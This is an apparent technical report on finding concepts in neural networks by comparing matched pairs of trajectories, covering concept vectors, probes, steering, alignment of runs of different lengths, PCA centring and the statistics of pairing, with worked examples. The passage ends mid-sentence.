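# Finding concepts in neural networks by comparing pairs of trajectories

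## What a pair of trajectories can show that one cannot

Comparing pairs of trajectories is a technique from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. A trajectory is a sequence of states, actions or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), together with the network's internal numbers at each step. Researchers take two trajectories that agree in most respects but differ in one behaviour or outcome, such as a line of chess moves that a program preferred and one that it rejected, or a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same sum. They then look for systematic differences inside the network and treat these as candidates for the concept behind the difference in behaviour or outcome. The technique is most attractive when nobody has a list of concepts to search for. A program that taught itself chess may well use ideas that players have no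 words for, and a search through human chess terms would miss them.

### Activations and concept vectors

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called the layer's activation for that input. These lists are long. GPT-2-XL, a language model used for many of the tests in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), has 1,600 numbers per token at each layer. One late layer of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, produces 16,384 numbers for a single position, according to *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023).

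Such a list gives each input a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. A concept vector is a direction in that space, and inputs further along it are supposed to have more of the concept. An input's score is the inner product of its activation and the concept vector, calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. For example, with three numbers instead of thousands, take the concept vector (2, 0, −1). An input with activation (3, 5, 1) scores 6 + 0 − 1 = 5, and an input with activation (1, 5, 2) scores 2 + 0 − 2 = 0. The middle number in each activation doesn't affect the score because the concept vector has a zero there.

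Whether concepts are directions is an empirical question. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong claim, that networks represent every feature as a direction, from a weak one, that they represent some features that way. The strong claim is false, because several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak claim has plenty of support, but each result covers one concept in one layer of one model and guarantees little about other cases.

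### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of activations. In an example that Lee and colleagues retell, researchers trained probes on a network that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62–75% accurate, but probes for whether the stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The activations had contained the information all along, but the first probes used labels that didn't match how the network encoded it. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes also found many human chess concepts in that program, although it never saw a human game.

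But a probe needs labels, so it finds only what someone thought to label. Its success is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a probe can separate two classes even when no single consistent direction leads from one to the other.

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder without labels. This separate network learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of features, under a penalty that keeps nearly all the features at zero for any given input. Researchers use these features instead of single neurons because one neuron often responds in several unrelated contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) names superposition as a suspected cause, meaning that the network represents more features in a layer than the layer has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The best-known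 example of a sparse autoencoder feature is one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and described in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Its strongest activations were almost entirely on mentions of the bridge. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, though the autoencoder was trained only on text.

Few features are that tidy. To label a feature, somebody has to look at the inputs that activate it and guess what they have in common. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and treats such a label as a hypothesis that is weakly supported until it predicts the feature's behaviour on new examples, ideally including near misses.

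Steering means changing activations while the network runs, usually by adding a vector, and observing how the output changes. Turner and colleagues subtracted the activation for the prompt "Hate" from the activation for "Love" and added the result while a model continued the sentence "I hate you because". The model produced an insult without the vector, but with it the continuation was "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. A successful steering experiment is evidence that moving activations along a direction changes the network's behaviour. A probe can't provide this evidence, because it can pick up information that the network contains but never uses.

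### Why subtract

Suppose a researcher wants the direction for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and has one sycophantic answer to work from. The activation for that answer reflects the sycophancy, but also the topic, the language, the length of the text, the last word, the fact that this is a conversation, and everything else the network registers. The researcher can't tell from the activation alone which part is the sycophancy. Templeton and colleagues give some idea of how much is mixed together. With dictionaries of one million to 34 million features, they found that fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and the activations rebuilt from those features left up to 35% of the variation unexplained.

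Now add a second text with the same question and an answer that disagrees with the user. The two form a contrast pair, and their activations are, to a first approximation,

$$h^{+} = s + c + n^{+}, \qquad h^{-} = s + n^{-}.$$

Here $s$ is the shared part (topic, language, format), $c$ is what the concept contributes, and $n^{+}$ and $n^{-}$ are noise, meaning whatever is peculiar to each text. Subtracting the negative activation from the positive one removes $s$ and leaves $c$ plus the difference between the two noise terms. A pair on another topic has a different shared part, which also cancels, and different noise. Averaging the differences over many pairs therefore keeps $c$, while the noise largely cancels because it points in a different direction for each pair. If the pairs are independent, averaging a hundred of them reduces the noise to about a tenth of its size in a single pair.

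In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues built their pairs on this principle. Both members of a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, and only the answer letter at the end differs. They then prompted the language model Llama 2 for an opinion on eating nothing but dessert. The response called the diet a great idea when they added the sycophancy vector, and did not recommend it when they subtracted the vector.

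The equations are idealised in assuming that the parts simply add up and that $c$ is the same in every pair. A more serious problem is that subtraction removes only what the two members share. If something besides the concept differs in every pair, and always in the same direction, averaging preserves it along with $c$. Such a property is a confound. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) dealt with one in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. To find the direction for truth, they turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one ending in the answer "Yes" and the other in "No". The two statements therefore differed in their final word as well as in whether they were true. To reduce the effect of the final word, they subtracted the average "Yes" activation from the activations of all the "Yes" statements, and likewise for "No", so that the two groups no longer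 sat in separate clusters.

That worked because they could name the confound, but often nobody can. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that prompts written to differ in one concept also tend to differ in length, syntax or answer format, and superposition makes this problem worse. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that even when a concept has a direction, a vector from a limited set of examples can pick up other factors that happen to occur with the concept.

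### Concepts that take time

So far each member of a pair has been a single input. Schut and colleagues distinguish static concepts, which a single state can show, from dynamic concepts, which appear only over a sequence of states. Their example is driving. One photograph can show that a car is on the highway, but it takes three to show that the car is accelerating, because two photographs a second apart give only one speed. In chess, a player can judge from one position how much space each side has. A plan to move the pieces to the other side of the board takes many moves, and any one position along the way may look unremarkable.

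A single activation may still contain a dynamic concept. A language model computes its activation at each token from all the earlier tokens, and a driving network that receives the last few camera frames could well represent acceleration in one activation. But to find the concept's direction, a researcher has to sort examples into those that have the concept and those that lack it, and this can't be done for a dynamic concept by looking at single states.

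A single trajectory supplies the sequence, but the problem of the mixed activation returns in a new form, because many things change steadily along any trajectory. For example, pieces leave the chessboard, a text gets longer, or a robot's arm gets nearer to the cup. If the activation along a direction rises from step to step, that direction might represent the plan, or it might just track how far along things are. Comparing two trajectories at the same step removes much of this ambiguity, since both are equally far along.

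Some concepts leave no trace in the trajectory that embodies them. Schut and colleagues describe what chess players call prophylaxis, where a program may choose a line because it avoids something, such as the loss of a piece. In the chosen line the piece stays on the board, as it does in many ordinary games. The loss happens only in the line the program rejected, so a researcher has to look at both lines to see why the program made its choice.

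The two trajectories in a pair also have to start from the same place. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give a small example with an AI agent that fixes software. The agent attempted two tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor uses no information from the run itself and scores every attempt with its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. The usual measure is the chance that a random failed run gets a higher score than a random successful one, with ties counting half. There are 100 possible pairs of a failed run and a successful one. In 81 of them, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor is right. Another 18 are ties within one task, and one is wrong. The total is 0.90, which looks excellent, but within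 either task the predictor scores 0.50, the same as guessing.

A vector computed from a pool of successes and a pool of failures can go wrong in the same way, by capturing which tasks are hard. This happens in practice. In *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary probes to predict from a language model's activations whether its solution to a school maths problem would be correct. Averaged over four models, the probes scored 0.68 on the same measure when telling correct solutions from incorrect ones across different problems, but 0.55 among attempts at a single problem.

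Trajectories are harder to match than short prompts. Two prompts can differ in only one word, but two chess lines diverge at the first different move and may have little in common ten moves later. The shared part that subtraction is supposed to remove shrinks as the lines go on. Matching by step can also fail because, as He and colleagues observe, the second step of one solution may still be setting up the problem while the second step of another is already the main calculation.

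### From word vectors to whole games

This arithmetic predates today's language models. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) popularized the finding that the vector for "King", minus "Man", plus "Woman", is closest to the vector for "Queen". The difference between two words' vectors seemed to isolate a relation such as gender, but less reliably than this example suggests. Lee and colleagues cite one popular set of word vectors that solved 75% of such analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one.

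Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, applied the idea inside image classifiers and named the resulting directions concept activation vectors. To find a direction for "striped", they trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of striped pictures from those of random pictures, and took the direction perpendicular to the boundary. They could then measure how much the network's classification of a picture as "zebra" depended on stripes. The two groups were not matched, so a vector could also capture things that tend to appear with the concept. When they used a vector for "CEO" to rank pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because chief executives often wear them. Any random collection of pictures also yields a vector, so they repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and kept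 only concepts that gave consistent results.

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers began applying the method to language models, using matched pairs of prompts. Burns and colleagues came first, with true and false statements. Turner and colleagues then used single pairs, and Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists two more methods from the same period: Inference-Time Intervention, which shifts only the components of a model that best separate true from false answers, and Representation Engineering, which also starts from contrast pairs.

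The step to whole trajectories came in October 2023, when a preprint by Schut and colleagues compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with inferior lines it had considered in its search. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues published the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in March 2025. Researchers have since applied the idea to other systems. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026), for instance, contrasts successful and failed trajectories of language-model agents and uses the differences to steer later attempts.

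Much of the work called "contrastive" compares short prompts rather than pairs of trajectories, and a good deal of it compares groups without pairing their members. *Closing the Loop* (2026) derives a vector for pitch in a music-writing model by taking the difference between the averages of 1,280 high-pitched and 1,280 low-pitched samples, without matching individual pieces. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) does form pairs, but after the fact and token by token, by looking up the most similar activation in the opposite group. This report is about comparing sequences, and studies of prompts and groups matter to it mainly because work on sequences adopted their methods, along with their confounds.

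## Choosing pairs and turning them into a concept vector

Since subtraction can't tell the concept from a confound, much of the work comes before any arithmetic, in deciding what to compare with what.

### Where the pairs come from

A program that plans by searching, such as AlphaZero, produces pairs automatically, because each search yields a preferred line and rejected ones. The lines in a pair share a starting position and a network, but after the first different move everything can vary, including the number of pieces left and the safety of each king. Choosing pairs this way also builds in a difference, since the program usually evaluates the preferred line as better. A vector from such pairs may therefore partly represent "winning", regardless of which plan the researcher hoped to find.

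Language models choose words partly at random, so one question can yield many different solutions even without a tree search. He and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per question and paired correct ones with incorrect ones. *Neural Procedural Memory* did much the same with 16 attempts at each agent task. The solutions in a pair share a task and its difficulty, but they can differ in method, wording and length. They can also differ in luck, since a solution with a flawed argument still counts as correct if the final answer is right. Questions the model always or never solves supply no pairs, so only questions of middling difficulty remain. A researcher can form 256 pairs from 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions, but these pairs are far from independent because they reuse the same 32 texts.

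On a hard task, the agent may never succeed, so *Neural Procedural Memory* also compares good and bad steps within a single failed attempt. A step counts as bad if the agent repeats an identical command or gets an error from its environment, and the remaining steps count as good. Both groups then come from the same task and attempt, but they differ in when the steps happened and what the agent was doing. These rules agreed fairly well with a language model that judged samples of the steps (a false-positive rate of 0.6% and a false-negative rate of 6.3%). But the rules use only surface features, so a bad plan that the agent carries out without errors counts as good. A linear classifier separated the two groups with over 99% accuracy in all four test environments, but it may have done so just by detecting repetition and error messages.

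Written pairs give the most control. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) used about 250 pairs of sentences for each of 17 concepts, such as sarcasm, urgency and negation. The two sentences in a pair are minimal edits of each other, so the topic and most of the wording stay fixed and ideally only the concept varies. Language models wrote the sentences, and human raters passed only 119 of the 180 pairs they checked. None of the ten pairs for moral valence passed, because the sentences meant to be morally neutral were morally bad. A vector from such pairs runs from bad to good instead of from neutral to moral. A classifier won't reveal the mistake, because good and bad sentences are at least as easy to separate as moral and neutral ones.

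Editing one member of each pair can make the vector represent the editing itself instead of the intended concept. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) computed mean differences for prompts modified along six dimensions. The six vectors shared one component that accounted for at least 68% of their variation in every model. The paper interprets this component as a signal that somebody had modified the prompt. A neutral edit to the other member of each pair might cancel it.

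Minimal edits also work poorly on long trajectories. If someone changes one step in a forty-step software repair, the later steps no longer follow from it, and rerunning the agent from that point changes all of them.

### The cost of close matching

Researchers can instead match trajectories that have already been recorded, discarding most of them. In *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) started with 66,000 recorded runs of AI agents fixing bugs. They looked for pairs of runs on the same version of the same code, then narrowed these to pairs whose fixes changed the same file, then the same function or class, and whose bug reports were different but related. They masked the text of the edits so that nobody could match a run to its fix just by reading it. The language model GPT 5.4 then rejected pairs with giveaways, for example if one run was much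 longer or if only one had inspected the relevant file, and people checked the doubtful cases. This left about 1,000 pairs, containing at most 2,000 runs, or 3% of the original pool.

These pairs were used to train a model to pick which of two runs had produced a given fix, not for interpretation. The two runs deal with different bugs, so the pairs don't contrast success with failure and couldn't supply a vector for that contrast. Still, anyone comparing long agent runs with this much held fixed can expect losses on a similar scale.

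Adding pairs reduces noise but doesn't remove a confound, so a thousand pairs without a confound can easily be better than thirty thousand with one. The number of pairs needed depends on the network. Henry split each concept's pairs in half, computed a direction from each half, and measured the cosine between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The cosine averaged 0.97 across seven models but only 0.76 in an eighth, Gemma-2-2b. Henry's fitted curve implies that a typical concept needs about 60 pairs to reach 0.95 in GPT-2 and about 930 in Gemma-2-2b. A thousand pairs would be enough for most concepts in either model if trajectories were no noisier than short sentences, but they probably are noisier.

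Close matching has another problem that more data can't fix. The surviving pairs come from functions that had at least two related bugs, so a direction found there may not hold elsewhere. Matching can even remove the concept. If careful agents take longer because they run more tests, a filter that requires equal length will discard the pairs in which carefulness shows most clearly.

### Aligning trajectories of different lengths

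Suppose one attempt at a task takes 12 steps and another takes 20. Both spend their first five steps reading the code. The longer attempt then spends eight steps on an approach that fails, and both finish with the same seven repair steps. Which step of the longer attempt should a researcher compare with step 6 of the shorter one, where the repair begins?

Matching by step number pairs step 6 of the shorter attempt with step 6 of the longer one, where the longer attempt is just entering the blind alley. The advantage is that both attempts have gone through about the same number of steps. But step 12, the end of the shorter attempt, is then paired with a step at which the longer one is still lost, and steps 13 to 20 are left unpaired. Over many pairs, the comparisons at high step numbers come only from pairs in which both attempts were long, and those pairs are likely to involve harder tasks.

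Going by fraction completed, step 6 is 5/11 of the way from the first step to the last, and its nearest counterpart is step 10. He and colleagues use a coarser version of this. They divide every solution into $K$ phases and assign step $j$ of a solution with $L$ steps to phase

$$b = 1 + \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{(j-1)(K-1)}{L-1}\right).$$

With five phases, phase 1 contains steps 1–2 of the shorter attempt and steps 1–3 of the longer one, and phase 5 contains steps 11–12 and 18–20. The beginnings and ends now match, and every step is used. However, the formula assumes that the extra steps are spread evenly, when here they all come in one block. Phase 3 therefore compares the start of the repair in the shorter attempt (steps 6–7) with steps 9–12 of the longer one, which all lie in the blind alley. That may suit a researcher studying what being lost looks like, but it hides subtler differences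 in how the two attempts did the repair. A monitor also can't calculate the fraction during a live run, because the total number of steps isn't known until the attempt ends.

The last option is to align by event, such as the first edit to a file, the first test or the last token before the final answer. If the event is the start of the repair, step 6 is paired with step 14, so the comparison is between the same stage of both attempts. But this leaves out the blind alley, which may be what distinguishes them. It also excludes attempts in which the event never occurs, many of which will be failures. Events near the end have another problem, because the activation just before an answer may simply contain the answer.

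There is little direct evidence on which alignment is best. He et al. found that activations formed clearer groups by phase than by step number, scoring 0.53 against 0.36 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But the phase analysis looked within single questions, while the step analysis mixed questions together, so the alignment may explain only part of the difference. The step count also depends on how a step is defined. In this study, a step ends at a text marker such as "Step 2" or "Next", so a model that writes fewer markers appears to take fewer steps.

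### Which layer and which tokens to read

At each step, the network has an activation for every token at every layer. The choice of layer matters because a concept's direction changes across layers. Henry calculated the mean difference at each layer of 29 models and found the stretches of layers where each concept's positive and negative examples move apart and then closer again. The concept's directions at the first and last layers of such a stretch had an average cosine similarity of only 0.285. A vector computed at one layer can therefore represent the same concept poorly a few layers later.

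Researchers often take the concept vector from the layer where the positive and negative examples are furthest apart. Henry compared this layer with the one just after the end of the stretch by removing the direction found at each and measuring how much separation between the examples remained at the network's final layer. Removal at the later layer left less separation for 341 of 493 combinations of concept and model. But it did better than removal at control layers of similar depth for only 263, which is no better than chance, so the advantage came from depth and not from that particular layer. The test also favours later layers, because removing a direction later leaves the network fewer layers in which to rebuild what it lost.

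For steering, the middle layers tend to work better. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, found that the effect on Llama-7B-Chat grew up to about layer 13 and then declined. *Neural Procedural Memory* steers at layers 17 to 19 of two Qwen3 models, whereas He and colleagues mostly worked with the last layer. Since no layer suits every model and purpose, researchers often try several. They then have to test the best one on examples they didn't use to choose it, because its score on the original examples is partly luck.

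The main choice of tokens is between the last one and an average. The last token's activation can draw on everything before it, so it can summarise a whole trajectory without aligning the trajectories. *Neural Procedural Memory* uses it to compare successful attempts with failed ones. But it also reflects how the attempt ended. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, a successful run ends when the task is done, while a failed run may end because it reached the limit of 50 turns. A vector computed from last tokens could largely represent that difference.

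An average depends less on any one word, but it dilutes concepts that are active only briefly. A concept active on three of sixty tokens contributes a twentieth of its strength. For good and bad steps, *Neural Procedural Memory* averages over the tokens in each step and then over the steps, so a step of 10 tokens counts as much as one of 90. A plain average over all 100 tokens would give the longer step nine times the weight. He et al. average only the four tokens just before the next step begins, a compromise between using the last token and averaging them all. Because *Neural Procedural Memory* uses the last token for one kind of pair and averages for the other, its results can't show which is better.

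### From many differences to one direction

Once each pair has a positive activation $h_i^{+}$ and a negative one $h_i^{-}$, the difference is $d_i = h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}$. Most studies reduce the differences to one direction with a mean, a principal component or a probe. (Research on chess programs has added a sparse optimisation and contrastive sparse autoencoders.)

The mean difference over $n$ pairs is

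$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right).$$

The average difference across pairs equals the average positive activation minus the average negative one. If each example appears in exactly one pair, shuffling the partners therefore doesn't change the vector, and pairing affects it only by determining which examples are included. Consider the agent that solved one software task in nine of ten attempts and another in only one of ten. Let the average activations for the two tasks be $t_1$ and $t_2$, and let success add $c$ to either. The pooled successes average $0.9t_1 + 0.1t_2 + c$, and the pooled failures average $0.1t_1 + 0.9t_2$. Their difference is $c + 0.8(t_1 - t_2)$, which includes most of the difference between the tasks as well as the effect of success. Subtracting within each task first, and then averaging over the two tasks, gives $c$.

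The first principal component of the differences is the direction of length 1 along which they are largest overall. Formally, it is the unit vector $w$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w \cdot d_i)^2.$$

Suppose there are two pairs, with differences $(2, 1, 0)$ and $(2, -1, 1)$, where the first coordinate is the concept and the other two are noise. Their mean is $(2, 0, 0.5)$. The noise cancels in the second coordinate, but some remains in the third. The first principal component is about $(0.96, -0.04, 0.26)$, which points in almost the same direction as the mean. Both vectors point mostly along the concept coordinate because the concept is the largest part of each difference.

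However, the usual form of principal component analysis (PCA) first centres the data by subtracting the mean. Subtracting $(2, 0, 0.5)$ from the two differences leaves $(0, 1, -0.5)$ and $(0, -1, 0.5)$. These lie on a single line, so the first component is proportional to $(0, 1, -0.5)$, and its concept coordinate is zero. Centred PCA finds the direction in which the differences vary most from pair to pair, and the concept doesn't vary because it contributed 2 to both. Centring therefore removes a concept most completely when the pairs isolate it well and it contributes the same amount to each difference.

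The same problem arises with robot motions. *Constraint-Decomposed Impedance Control from Generative Policy for Articulated Object Manipulation* (2026) leaves its data uncentred because when a robot operates something like a hinge, nearly all its motions go in the same direction, and centring would remove that direction.

Some methods centre the data without removing the concept. *EasySteer* (2025), a software package for steering language models, has an option to subtract each pair's midpoint from both members, which leaves plus and minus half their difference. These points already have a mean of zero, so centring them again changes nothing, and in the example the result is again $(0.96, -0.04, 0.26)$. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) multiplies each difference by $+1$ or $-1$ at random before applying PCA. With many pairs, the concept then points each way about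 half the time, so it cancels out of the mean and centring does not remove it. With only two pairs, this works if the signs differ.

*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes its method as centring the pair differences and then taking the first principal component. This works if the order within pairs is random, but if every difference is positive minus negative, centring removes the part the differences have in common.

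The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary. *Directional Nonlinear Principal Components* (2026) traces this to the square in the definition, which gives $w$ and $-w$ the same score. In the example, $(-0.96, 0.04, -0.26)$ is just as valid an answer, and adding it to a network's activations would push against the concept. The mean difference has a fixed sign because it is always positive minus negative, but a component's sign has to be checked against labelled examples, separately at each layer. *EasySteer* compares the average scores of the positive and negative examples and reverses the vector if the negatives score higher. This doesn't help if the component leaves out the concept. The inner product of $(0, 1, -0.5)$ with the mean difference is $-0.25$, so the rule would reverse it to $(0, -1, 0.5)$, which still has a zero in the concept's coordinate.

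### Directions for reading and directions for steering

Another way to get a concept vector is to train a linear probe, most commonly logistic regression. The probe learns weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is high for positive activations and low for negative ones, and the weights serve as the concept vector. An ordinary probe doesn't use the pairing, so He et al. train on the differences within pairs, with $h^{+} - h^{-}$ labelled 1 and $h^{-} - h^{+}$ labelled 0.

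*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that a mean difference depends only on the centres of the two groups, whereas a probe learns from all the training activations and may separate the groups better. A probe can do this partly by using coordinates that are unrelated to the concept. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $(c + n, n)$, where $c$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and $n$ is noise. Given enough data, the mean difference is $(1, 0)$. But the ideal probe is $(1, -1)$, because subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels the noise and leaves $c$. Steering along $(1, -1)$ would therefore change the second coordinate too, even though it doesn't depend on the concept.

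*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) borrows two terms from neuroimaging for this distinction. A "filter" is the direction that is easiest to read a concept from, which is what a probe gives. A "pattern" is the direction in which activations move, which is what a mean difference gives. In the paper's tests on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, results improved steadily as the direction was shifted from the filter towards the pattern.

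Probes read concepts more accurately than the mean difference does. Over 102 combinations of concept and model, Henry measured the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. On new examples, a logistic regression probe reached 0.998 and the mean difference 0.965. The two scored about the same on most combinations, and the gap came mainly from 22 in which the mean difference did badly and the probe scored 0.119 higher on average. Henry kept each pair together when dividing the data into training and test sets, because otherwise the probe could have trained on a sentence almost identical to one in the test set.

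Centring explains the apparent contradiction in the evidence on PCA. Im and Li steered a model towards seven behaviours on multiple-choice questions, and the mean difference beat both PCA and a classifier on all seven. For refusal, the average probability of the intended answer was 88% with the mean difference, 79% with the classifier and 64% with PCA. When they plotted the activations for one behaviour, the positive and negative examples differed mostly at right angles to the PCA vector. The two-pair example would lead us to expect this, because PCA as they describe it looks for variance around the mean. Henry used uncentred PCA and found it almost as good as the mean difference at telling examples apart, with an average gap of 0.007 at one layer and 0.005 at another. The gap was large (0.139) only in the 26 of 204 comparisons where the two directions differed most, which happens when the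 variation between pairs outweighs the concept.

Another weakness of Im and Li's comparison is that it didn't match the vectors' lengths. They scaled the principal component to length 1, left the mean difference at its natural length, and multiplied each by at most 3, so PCA may have done poorly partly because its push was too weak. They report that the classifier's vector pointed in a similar direction to the mean difference but was much shorter. On open-ended questions, the classifier came out ahead for three of the seven behaviours. *EasySteer* reports a truthfulness test in which PCA did best, raising the multiple-choice accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 51% to 63%, while the mean difference and the probe each reached 57%. On a smaller Qwen model, the mean difference was slightly ahead of PCA, at 60% against 59%.

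The mean difference is therefore a sensible default for steering, though it isn't guaranteed to work best, and a probe is usually better for detection. If the two point in very different directions, the pairs are worth checking again. In the study of prompts modified along six dimensions, the mean differences mostly shared one direction, while the six probes were nearly at right angles to one another. The mean differences had picked up a shared signal that the probes had learned to exclude.

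## What the mathematics guarantees and what it leaves open

### How much noise matching removes

The noise left in a mean difference depends on the number of pairs and on how closely the two members of each pair resemble each other. Take a single coordinate of the activation, and suppose it has the same variance, $\sigma^2$, among positive members as among negative ones. If the correlation between the two members of a pair is $\rho$, the variance of their difference is

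$$\operatorname{Var}(h^{+}-h^{-}) = \sigma^2+\sigma^2-2\rho\sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

Averaging the differences over $n$ independent pairs divides the variance by $n$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the variance of a single pair's difference is 2 if its members are unrelated and 0.2 if they have a correlation of 0.9, so a hundred matched pairs give the same precision as a thousand unmatched ones.

The gain comes from collecting matched data, and it remains even if the calculation ignores which items were paired. Shuffling the partners leaves the mean difference unchanged and only makes the estimated error wrong. A researcher who treats the two groups as unrelated will calculate a variance of 2 when the true variance is 0.2.

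*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the reduction in variance from pairing "free" when comparing two language models' test scores, because both models answer the same questions anyway. Matching trajectories, however, usually means discarding data. Suppose a researcher starts with 66,000 runs, as Xu and colleagues did, half of them successful, and close matching leaves 1,000 pairs with a correlation of 0.9. If the measurement on each run has variance 1, the variance of the mean difference is 0.2/1,000, or 0.0002. Pairing every success with a random failure gives 33,000 pairs and a variance of 2/33,000, or about 0.00006. Random pairing therefore gives a less noisy estimate in this example, so the reason to match strictly would be to control for confounds.

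A correlation of 0.9 may also be optimistic. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) compared image classifiers' results on pictures before and after a disturbance, and reported the paired variance as a fraction of the unpaired variance. This fraction is $1-\rho$ if both members of a pair have the same variance. It was about one third for digital corruptions, but close to one for extreme cases of recaptured images, where the classifiers' results hardly varied, leaving little shared variation to subtract. Trajectories probably become less correlated as they diverge. If $\rho$ falls from 0.9 just after the split to 0.5 some steps later, the later comparison needs five times as many pairs.

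Dividing the noise variance by $n$ is only correct when the $n$ pairs are independent. Averaging all 256 pairs of 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions gives the same vector as matching each correct solution with a different incorrect one, so the other 240 pairs add no precision. Steps within a trajectory can be correlated too. If the differences at the 40 steps of one pair of trajectories all have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, averaging them reduces the noise about as much as averaging two independent steps. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a standard error for questions that come in related groups, and the same calculation works for trajectories grouped by task.

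Small errors in each coordinate also add up over thousands of coordinates. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) computed vectors for concepts such as betrayal from 20 positive and 20 negative sentences, in a model whose layers have 4,096 dimensions. If every coordinate had independent noise with variance 1, the squared error of such a vector would average 4,096 × 2/20, or about 410, so the error would be about 20 units long. If the concept shifted activations by 10 units, the estimate would have a cosine of about 0.44 with the true direction. Matching the sentences in pairs whose noise had a correlation of 0.9 would raise the cosine to about 0.84. Noise in real networks is far from equal in all directions, so these figures only illustrate the scale of the problem.

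### Why a perfect fit proves little

A direction $w$ fits a pair if the positive member scores higher than the negative one, that is, if $w \cdot d_i > 0$. When a layer has thousands of dimensions and there are only a handful of pairs, some direction will almost always fit them all. If the differences $d_i$ are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, the equations $w \cdot d_i = 1$ have a solution, and that solution fits every pair.

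This is true even if the labels are wrong. In the earlier example, the differences were $(2, 1, 0)$ and $(2, -1, 1)$, with the concept in the first coordinate. If somebody mislabels the second pair, its difference becomes $(-2, 1, -1)$. The direction $(0, 1, 0)$ then fits both pairs, even though it has no component along the concept.

The problem persists well beyond the point where the differences stop being independent. Kabluchko and Tarasov (2026), in *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls*, give a new proof of Wendel's theorem, a classical result that covers this case. Let coin flips decide which member of each pair counts as positive. With $n$ pairs in $D$ dimensions, and no $D$ of the differences linearly dependent, the probability that some direction fits every pair is

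$$\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{j=0}^{D-1}\binom{n-1}{j}.$$

*Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) describes this probability as the chance that $n-1$ fair coin flips give fewer than $D$ heads. In three dimensions, it is 7/8 for four pairs, 1/2 for six and 9% for ten. In 4,096 dimensions, it falls to 1/2 at 8,192 pairs. A fit is practically certain with 7,000 randomly labelled pairs and practically impossible with 9,000. So a probe that perfectly separates a thousand training pairs in a 4,096-dimensional layer is no evidence of a concept, because some probe would separate them under any labelling.

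A direction is more convincing if it fits pairs that nobody used to choose it, though five pairs are still few. If the five differences are orthogonal, a random direction gets each sign right with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so it gets all five right with probability $(1/2)^5 = 1/32$. We should therefore expect about 31 of a thousand random directions to get all five right.

Steps from one trajectory are correlated, which makes the test even easier to pass. If one line of play keeps more pieces than another at move 3, it probably still does at move 4, so a direction that gets the first comparison right tends to get the next one right too. Suppose the differences at five steps have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.5 with each other. A random direction's scores then behave like five independent random numbers, each minus the same sixth number. All five scores are positive only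 if the sixth number is the smallest of the six, which has probability 1/6. For 20 steps the probability is 1/21, compared with about one in a million if the differences were orthogonal.

*Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex* (2020) shows that for equal correlations above one half, the probability falls roughly as $n^{1-1/\rho}$. At $\rho = 0.8$, multiplying the number of steps by 16 only about halves it. Correlation doesn't always help, since differences that reverse direction from step to step are harder to fit. *On the Approximability of Boolean Max-k-CSP* (2026) proves a lower bound for any pattern of correlations $R$ among $m$ normally distributed scores:

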